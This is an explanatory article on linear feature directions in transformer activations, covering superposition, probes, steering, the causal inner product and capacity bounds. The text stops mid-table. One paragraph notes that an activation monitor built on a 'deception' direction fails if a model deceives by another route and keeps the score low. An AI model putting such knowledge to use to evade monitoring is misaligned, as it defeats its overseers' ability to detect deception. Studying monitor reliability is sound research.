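# Linear feature directions in transformer activations and how causal claims about them are tested

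## Activations, features and directions: the background

A linear feature direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal activations along which researchers propose that the network stores a particular property of its input, such as whether a passage is in French or a film review is favourable. The idea belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. Most of the research on it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current large language models. A researcher may claim only that an observer can recover a property from the activations, or that the model itself relies on the direction to produce its output. The second claim is causal and needs different evidence, and much of the dispute in this literature is over whether a given experiment provides it.

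### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of them, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps in between. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which is a list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each made of two blocks. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at earlier positions and the current one, so that the vector at "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A feedforward block treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.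 Both blocks add their result to the vector that was already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is the running vector at a token position, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Later layers access it through linear maps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in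 large ones, and is a few thousand in many of the models in this literature.

The individual entries of the residual stream are not special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different entries. Researchers have little reason to expect any single entry to mean something, so they look for directions instead. Inside the feedforward block, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, single units do sometimes have a clear meaning. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

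### Projection, and why random directions barely overlap

Projecting an activation onto a direction measures how much of that direction the activation contains. A direction is a unit vector, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. The projection is the dot product, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if an activation is h = (3, 1, 2) and a direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. If u represented "this text is in French", 2.6 would be the activation's score for French. Adding 2u to h raises the score to 4.6. Subtracting 2.6u from h gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose score is zero. Experiments on real models use the same arithmetic with longer lists.

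Dividing the projection by the length of the activation gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions picked at random are close to orthogonal. The dot product of their unit vectors is a sum of d terms, one for each dimension, and each term is as likely to be negative as positive. The terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of 1/√d. With d = 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle. We therefore learn little from finding that two feature directions are nearly orthogonal, since this would happen by chance, whereas a cosine of 0.1 would need an explanation. The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. In real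 models, Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which makes chance overlaps larger than 1/√d.

### From word analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that such directions carry meaning predates the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied word vectors that a neural language model had learned by predicting text. They found that a given relation between words tended to correspond to a roughly constant offset between vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". This method answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions correctly, while random guessing over the vocabulary would have scored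 close to zero.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tried to explain why offsets between word vectors should carry meaning, and built a method for making word vectors around the explanation. They started with ratios of co-occurrence. In a large body of text, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is 0.085 times as likely, and "water", which goes with both, is 1.36 times as likely. They fitted the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of how often the two occur together. Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the equation for "ice" shows that the offset between the two, dotted with a third word's vector, approximates the logarithm of that word's ratio, up to a constant. The result is higher for "solid" and lower for "gas". Because the fitting procedure builds this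 meaning into the offsets, GloVe is weaker evidence that networks develop such a format without being designed to than the 2013 result is.

GloVe's best vectors correctly answered 75.0% of 19,544 questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". Two years later, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) showed that this figure depended heavily on the questions. Their paper, *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced BATS, a larger and better balanced test with 99,200 questions in 40 categories. They trained their own GloVe vectors with the original settings, and these scored 80.4% on the old test but 28.5% on BATS. More than half of the old test's semantic questions were about countries and their capitals, a relation that vector offsets handle well. Offsets did poorly on dictionary relations such as synonymy, or part and whole.

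Some relations do correspond to directions in word vectors, but accuracy on analogy questions is a poor guide to which ones. The standard scoring excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed that rule and found that the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases, as if king − man + woman had come out closest to "king", and another word from the question in a further 5%. A baseline that ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the starting word got 70% of the plurals right, because "bananas" lies close to "banana". The offset method still beat every such baseline, but by very uneven margins. Instead of scoring the nearest word, *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured whether the offsets between related pairs are more parallel than expected by chance, and found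 that they are for a variety of word vectors.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the idea for neural networks in general under its now-standard name, the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). It holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. They consider three definitions of "feature" without firmly adopting any. In practice, the word means whatever property of the input a study tries to read from the activations or change in them. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and have directions W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Any other features present add terms of the same form. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, but the final step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear.

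Their main theoretical reason for expecting this is that features stored along directions are easy to access. A layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a unit in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step, while other formats would take several layers to decode. This argument is about what would be efficient for a network and leaves room for exceptions, so later authors have split the hypothesis into versions of different strength. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, a substantial share of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

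### Superposition

A model trained on all kinds of text presumably benefits from representing far more properties than its residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks do this through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. An n-dimensional space has at most n exactly orthogonal directions, but if a small fixed overlap is allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

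A small case shows the mechanism: three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. When the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three arrows from the origin set 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so when A is active at strength 1 it contributes −0.5 to the reading of B and −0.5 to the reading of C. This unwanted contribution is interference. The toy network deals with it by clipping negative readings to zero, which works as long as only one feature is active at a time:

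| Active features | Raw readings of A, B, C | Readings after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, each reads at half its true strength, and with all three active the arrows cancel and none can be read. Whether the packing is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, which is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a third feature.

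Experiments on small networks support this reasoning. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the clipping step never stored more features than they had dimensions. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the hypothesis to the caloric theory of heat, because it is useful to work with even if it turns out to be wrong.

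If it does hold in large models, every feature's direction overlaps with others, so every experiment on one direction also affects other features. In the triangle, adding one unit of A's direction to an activation also lowers the raw readings of B and C by 0.5 each. Projecting A's direction out of an activation in which only B is active cuts B's reading from 1 to 0.75. In thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two features is much smaller, but there are many more features. Fifty other active features with random overlaps of about 0.016 would together add noise of roughly 0.11 to a reading. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these overlapping features. They are auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

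### Information present and information used

Projection onto a direction can separate French text from English without error even if the model does not use that direction. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added, so a property can remain readable long after the last layer that used it, or even if no layer ever used it. If the rest of the network multiplies the third entry of the earlier toy activation (3, 1, 2) by zero, changing that entry from 2 to 200 has no effect on the output probabilities, even if the entry perfectly records the language of the text. A property may also be readable only because it tends to accompany another property that the model does use. For example, a direction for formal tone would help identify legal documents.

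Lee and colleagues distinguish the two claims that this example separates, and say the literature often conflates them. A formation claim is that a feature can be read linearly from the activations at a stated layer. A use claim is that later computation relies on that representation to produce the output. Beckmann and Queloz make much the same distinction, drawing on the philosophy of mind. They point out that any model that compresses text efficiently will contain internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Finding a correlate is therefore unsurprising, and on the accounts of representation they use, it counts as a representation only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour.

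The distinction matters in practice because people build safety tools on such directions. A monitor might project activations onto a "deception" direction and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This works only if the formation claim holds on the inputs the monitor receives in use. If the direction merely accompanied deception in the examples used to find it, a model could produce a deceptive answer by another route and the score would stay low. Steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, works only if later layers respond to the direction in the intended way. The best-known demonstration used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the feature was forced to ten times its normal maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge. They take this to show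 that the model actively exploits the feature. It certainly shows that later layers respond to the feature, but a setting so far outside the normal range is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

Researchers use several methods to gather evidence on whether a model uses a feature, and these differ in how much they can establish. A linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a feature from activations, tests whether the feature is readable. A rival proposal is to look for features in centroids, vectors that summarise how the network's output responds to its input near a given example. Steering experiments add a direction to the activations and test whether the output changes to match. Ablation experiments project a direction out and test whether a behaviour disappears. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces part of one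 input's activation with the same part from another input's run and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Perturbation studies change activations slightly in many directions and measure how strongly later layers respond. Studies of checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, test whether a feature becomes readable before it begins to affect the output. Other experiments encourage or suppress a direction during training and observe how the model's behaviour develops.

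## What the linear hypothesis claims, and what theory can prove about it

### Strong and weak versions

The linear representation hypothesis does not specify how many features have directions. Lee and colleagues, following an essay by Lewis Smith, separate two versions. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses has its own direction. A single exception refutes it, and researchers have found several, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features have directions, and most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on this version.

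The weak version cannot be refuted because it doesn't specify in advance which features it covers. If a team looks for a sarcasm direction and fails, a defender can reply that the claim never covered sarcasm. Finding directions for some features doesn't establish a general result either. A direction that separates "king" from "queen" is no evidence of a direction for gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a direction in one model may have no counterpart in its successor. A small change in how a study defines the feature can also reverse the result. Lee and colleagues cite work on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

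### A definition that evidence can refute

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should fix four things: the model, the location in it (such as a layer and token position), the feature, and the distribution of inputs. The formation claim then becomes an inequality. Write h(x) for the activation at that location on input x, and f(x) for the true value of the feature. The model represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

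average loss between W h(x) + b and f(x), over the chosen inputs ≤ ε

where ε is a stated error tolerance. If the feature is whether a text is in French, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ε = 0.05 allows 5% errors. If even the best linear classifier gets 8% wrong, the claim is false for that model, layer and set of texts.

The use claim applies only where the formation claim holds. It adds a specific intervention, a rule for replacing h(x) with a changed activation. The model uses the representation if this replacement produces the corresponding change in its output. In the French example, the rule might shift the activation's score from the French side to the English side, and the model should then continue the text in English. If the continuation stays in French or turns into gibberish, the claim fails.

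The definition sets a numerical tolerance for formation but none for use, so the researcher must decide how large and how consistent the change in output has to be. It also doesn't require a feature to be a single direction, because W can have several rows. For example, a linear classifier with seven outputs can distinguish the seven days of the week spaced around a circle, so a feature that counts against the strong version of the hypothesis can still satisfy this definition.

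### What a statistical test can reject

Some studies test the linear hypothesis statistically, against a null hypothesis. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Guo and colleagues, who found that embeddings align linearly with attributes such as gender and occupation more strongly than they do when attributes and embeddings are randomly re-paired. This result rejects the null hypothesis that the pairing carries no linear signal, but it does not establish that the format is linear, because a mostly nonlinear format with a weak linear trace would also align more strongly than random pairings would. For example, a probe with only 52% accuracy on 10,000 balanced examples is four standard errors above chance.

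Failing to reject a null hypothesis is no more conclusive than rejecting it, since the sample may be small or the feature badly defined. Lee and colleagues add that a null hypothesis needs an assumption about what activations would look like without linear structure. Some tests assume a Gaussian distribution, but rejecting that assumption doesn't rule out the many nonlinear alternatives. A more useful null hypothesis, based on Lee and colleagues' own tolerance ε, is that the error is at least ε. If a probe errs on 3% of 10,000 fresh inputs, we can clearly reject an error rate of 5% or more. That result directly supports the formation claim but provides no evidence about whether the model uses the feature.

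### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Researchers also disagree about what makes a representation linear in the first place. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three notions:

- Subspace: the differences between matched words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point the same way.
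- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They connect the three by looking at the last step of a language model. Let λ be the final activation, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y, which is that token's row in the matrix that produces the scores. The score of y is the dot product λ · γ(y), and the softmax makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

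log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences for all male–female pairs are parallel, their common direction is a probe that measures gender, since projecting λ onto it predicts which member of any pair the model favours. An intervention adds a vector v to λ, which changes the log ratio by v · (γ("queen") − γ("king")). To change gender without changing language, v needs a positive dot product with the male–female difference and a zero dot product with the English–French difference.

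The right vector to add when changing a concept is generally different from the direction used to read it. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the male–female difference is (1, 0) and the English–French difference is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log odds of a female word by 1, but also raises the log odds of a French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of a female word by 1 and leaves the log odds of a French word unchanged.

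### The causal inner product and its critics

Park and colleagues remove this mismatch by changing how they measure angles. An inner product multiplies two vectors to give a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The dot product is one example, and any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues defines an inner product uᵀMv. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that multiplying a concept's reading direction by the matrix of a causal inner product gives the vector to add, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. In the example, one such matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) orthogonal and turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

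Training does not determine this matrix. If we multiply all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose, every dot product between an activation and an unembedding vector stays the same, and so does every output probability. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it stays the same too, even though the angles between unembedding vectors can change. Park and colleagues therefore assume that knowing a random vocabulary word's value on one concept should help little in predicting its value on a separable one. Under this assumption, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors is a suitable M, although other choices also satisfy their equations. Using this M whitens the space, which means rescaling it so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions.

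*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tested its framework on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within pairs aligned with the concept's direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The paper also tested interventions with the prompt "Long live the", for which the model's most probable next word was "king". Adding the gender vector at strength 0.2 put "queen" first and "king" fifth, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five.

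This is good evidence about the last layer, but the unification covers only that layer, because the derivation requires taking the activation's dot product directly with the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. As Lee and colleagues point out, adding αv to an activation earlier in the network still raises its dot product with v by α times the squared length of v. But this increase follows from arithmetic alone, and the effect on the output depends on all the layers in between. The framework also applies only to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy.

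Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that orthogonality after whitening is not evidence of meaning. They mainly criticize a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and reports a pattern of right angles between a category and its subcategories. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and got the same pattern. They got it again with random, untrained unembedding vectors. They also found that words for joy were roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

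This happens partly because of the whitening and partly because of the number of dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then show the predicted right angles. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the vectors are only approximately orthogonal, with overlaps of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Golechha and colleagues conclude that an inner product must be clearly smaller than this to count as evidence. Their objection removes near-orthogonality as support for the framework, but it doesn't account for the intervention results or for the alignment within word pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with random pairs.

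Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps in practice by using it to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (how much the word vectors vary along each axis) but replaced the axes with random ones. The real version beat a plain alignment method in 50.3% of comparisons and the randomised version in 51.0%, so the particular axes made no detectable difference. Park and colleagues never claimed that their inner product would help with this task, which limits what the failure shows about their theory.

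Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions taken from final-layer activations lie mostly along axes where the unembedding vectors vary little, whereas differences between unembedding vectors lie mostly along axes where those vectors vary a lot. Some shift of this kind is expected from Park and colleagues' formula, because multiplying by the inverse covariance enlarges the low-variance components. Whatever the cause, directions computed from unembedding vectors are a poor substitute for directions computed from activations.

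### Probes and added vectors under a change of coordinates

The freedom to stretch the space is also a problem in layers other than the last. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the earlier example of rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match. They replace the rotation with any invertible matrix A, so every activation h becomes Ah. An added vector v is a difference between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe w has to give the same reading as before, so it becomes A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. Added vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of d numbers.

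A rescaling in two dimensions shows the consequences. Let A multiply the first coordinate by 10 and leave the second alone, and take h = (2, 1), v = (1, 1) and w = (1, 1):

| | Original coordinates | After the rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 1) | (20, 1) |
| Added vector v | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Reading w · h | 3 | 3 |
| Reading after adding v | 5 | 5 |
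| Cosine between v and w | 1 | 0.20 |
| Reading after adding w | 5 | 4.01 |

The network computes the same thing in both columns, and reading with w or steering with v works equally well in each. But v and w are identical in the original coordinates and 79 degrees apart after the rescaling. Many studies use the probe's weights as a steering vector, which here raises the reading by 2 in the original coordinates and by 1.01 in the rescaled ones. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that is consistent under all invertible changes of coordinates sends every probe to zero. A researcher therefore has to choose an inner product first, and the result depends on that choice.

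Other common measurements lose their meaning under some changes of coordinates and survive others:

| Quantity | Any invertible matrix | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of a subspace | same | same | same |
| Cosine between two directions | changes | same | same |
| Directions of greatest variance | changes | same | same |
| Norm of an added vector | changes | changes | same |

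For example, the added vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but the rescaling above turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. Doubling every coordinate of the original vectors would leave their cosine at zero but double their norms. A steering strength of 8 therefore means little unless the study also reports the typical norm of the activations.

How much this matters depends on the part of the network. An attention block computes how much one position draws on another from the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. In the basic form of attention, applying any invertible matrix to the keys and its inverse transpose to the queries leaves the output unchanged. Cosines between keys can therefore differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. Rotary position encodings, which many current models use, restrict these changes but still allow some directions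 to be stretched more than others. The changes don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to reject cosines measured there. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model, but they ask researchers who claim more to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### How many features fit

If models store far more features than they have dimensions, reading features linearly may not scale. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions linear reading needs. They split the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation means that the activation is the weighted sum introduced earlier, with one representation vector per feature. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength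 to within an error ε. They assume that there are m features and that at most k of them are active on any input.

The number of dimensions required depends on the decoder. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that roughly k log(m/k) dimensions suffice for a nonlinear decoder, which can remove interference between features by searching for the smallest combination that would produce the activation. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Linear probes therefore cannot always read features that are stored linearly.

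The square comes from interference adding up. When k features are active, each of the others can disturb a probe's reading, so keeping the total error below ε requires every overlap to be below about ε/k. Random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions, d, reaches about (k/ε)² log m. The lower bound uses the matrix of dot products between probe vectors and representation vectors. Its diagonal entries are equal or close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have large entries elsewhere, and Garg and colleagues show that if d is too small, some probe overlaps substantially with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates k of those features pushes the error past ε. Adding a bias and a standard activation function to the probe does not significantly improve the bound.

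With the constants in their construction, a million features with ten active at once and errors below 0.5 need about 22,000 dimensions. Increasing the number of features to a trillion only doubles this figure, while increasing the number active at once to twenty quadruples it. Even 22,000 dimensions exceeds the width of most models in this literature, but the guarantee covers the worst possible combination of active features. With the fifty overlapping features considered earlier, the typical disturbance was about 0.11, but it would reach 0.78 if all their contributions had the same sign. A real model may tolerate occasional large errors and so need fewer dimensions. The theorem shows that linear storage of an enormous number of features is possible in principle, but it provides no evidence that language models store features this way.

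Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost orthogonal while the probe still recovers the feature. Accurate recovery depends on each probe being nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of other features. In the earlier example, the representation vector for gender, (1, −1), is 45 degrees from its probe, (1, 0), and recovery is perfect. A feature's two vectors can be almost orthogonal only if the vectors are long. If all vectors have a length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide. So a low cosine between a probe and a steering vector does not show that they concern different features, which matters when numerically comparing probe directions with differences of means.

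### Why training might produce directions

A model may be able to represent concepts as linear directions without training ever leading it to do so. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that predicting the next token pushes a model towards linear directions. In their simplified model of language, each token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

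The first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the odds of male against female are the same in all of these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. The log odds of "queen" against "king" equal the dot product of the context's vector with the difference between the two word vectors, and likewise for "woman" against "man". Both differences then have the same dot product with every such context vector, so they are identical within the space those context vectors span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real language they often aren't.

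Jiang and colleagues get around this with an argument about gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error. In a context where the gender must be female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and the softmax approaches zero only as the difference between the two words' scores grows without limit. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". If the context vectors are held fixed, the direction of growth converges to the one that best separates female contexts from male ones. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the word pair, so the differences for all the pairs end up parallel. If the context vectors are also trained, the difference between female and male contexts aligns with the same direction.

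The proofs cover only a subproblem in which each context determines a single concept, and the joint result also assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. In simulations without these restrictions, with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, differences between the same sentences in French and in Spanish aligned better with related word-level concepts than with unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the complexity of real language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

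In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) base their explanation on the architecture. Attention blocks copy information between positions through linear maps, and a linear map also turns the final activation into scores. They prove that any feature the model decodes through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. This result is limited because their definition of a feature that the model can communicate already requires a linear map to recover it, and the existence of a fixed reading direction follows almost immediately from that assumption. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model stores a given feature in this form, which is an empirical question.

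Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe also worked well in those runs. A nonlinear output step therefore allows, but does not guarantee, formats that linear probes read badly. This fits the earlier argument by Elhage and colleagues that networks favour formats the next layer can read in one step. Ordinary transformers also contain nonlinear steps, in their feedforward blocks and in the choice of which positions to attend to. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in that choice may not follow their account.

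None of these arguments predicts where experiments find the clearest directions. The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. They also report that most of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer. Nor do the arguments explain why some relations are linear and others are not. In a study that Lee and colleagues describe, the relation between a country and its capital was approximately linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. Relations tended to be linear when the two items often occurred together in the training data, but nobody has established whether that frequency is the cause.

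## Evidence from reading activations: how candidate directions are found

Researchers estimate candidate directions from recorded activations because theory does not predict which features will have directions in a given model. They run the model on a set of texts, save the activation at one layer and one token position for each text, and compute a direction from the saved vectors. Most studies use the difference of means, a logistic probe, principal components or a sparse autoencoder. These methods differ in the labels they need and the quantities they optimise, so they can return different directions for the same feature. Some researchers instead perturb activations to find directions that produce a strong response in later layers, which goes beyond reading activations.

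### Difference of means

The difference of means requires a label for each text, stating whether it has the feature. The researcher averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

v = mean activation with the feature − mean activation without it

Dividing v by its length gives the direction. Ideally the texts come in matched pairs that differ only in the feature. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction separating correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with both correct and incorrect answers. Because the two answers in a pair follow the same question, most of what the question contributes to the activations cancels in the subtraction.

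With matched pairs, adding v to every activation that lacks the feature brings these activations closer to their matches, in total squared distance, than adding any other single vector. But v also includes any difference that the matching fails to remove. If correct answers tend to be longer, for example, v will partly be a direction for length.

### Logistic probes

A logistic probe needs the same labels but optimises classification. It converts an activation h into a probability that the feature is present:

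p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights:

loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + penalty × ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for texts with the feature and 0 for the rest, and the direction is w divided by its length. Unlike v, w depends on how the activations vary within each group as well as on the two group means. It also depends on the penalty. With groups of equal size, the first training step from w = 0 points along the difference of means. A very strong penalty keeps w close to that first step, so a heavily penalised probe gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

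### Why the two directions differ

Suppose activations have two coordinates and two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. The class means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best linear classifier multiplies this by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1):

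w ∝ Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8)

The angle between the two directions is about 39 degrees. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it gives no information about the class by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first therefore cancels much of that noise. The class means remain 1 apart, while the variance within each class falls from 1 to 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36. Accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

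Both (1, 0) and (1, −0.8) can be called "the direction" for this feature. The difference of means, (1, 0), describes how activations change when the feature changes, and adding it to every activation in the first class moves that class exactly onto the second. The classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), is the best one for detecting the feature in this particular noise. Adding it would also raise the probe's output, but it would push the two coordinates in opposite directions, although they normally move together. Yao and colleagues draw the same distinction between the added vector and the probe. Multiplying by the covariance matrix converts the probe's direction into that of the added vector, since Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0) is parallel to (1, 0). Only steering experiments can show which works better when added to a real model's activations.

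A low cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they read different features. If a second dataset had the same class means but a correlation of −0.8, its best classifier would be (1, 0.8). The two classifiers would be 77 degrees apart, even though the feature shifts the activations identically in both datasets.

In the models that Cho and colleagues studied, the logistic probe outperformed the difference of means on the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Depending on the model, the difference of means scored between 0.72 and 0.91, and the probe between 0.80 and 0.97. When they projected the activations onto the two to eight directions that covaried most with the labels, classifying each activation by the nearer class mean came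 within 0.02 of the probe's AUC.

On Qwen2-7B, the class means and the probe scored within half a percentage point of each other with up to 100 labelled examples. With 400, the class means scored 0.907 and the probe 0.894. Cho and colleagues say this is because a mean takes fewer examples to estimate than a separating boundary. If so, the advantage should be largest with the fewest labels, but on this model it appeared only with 200 or more.

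### Principal components

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which their projections vary most. It needs no labels, and when applied to raw activations it returns whatever varies most, which may have little to do with the feature. In the two-coordinate example, it follows the shared noise:

| Direction (unit vector) | Angle from the difference of means | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy |
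|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 1 | 69% |
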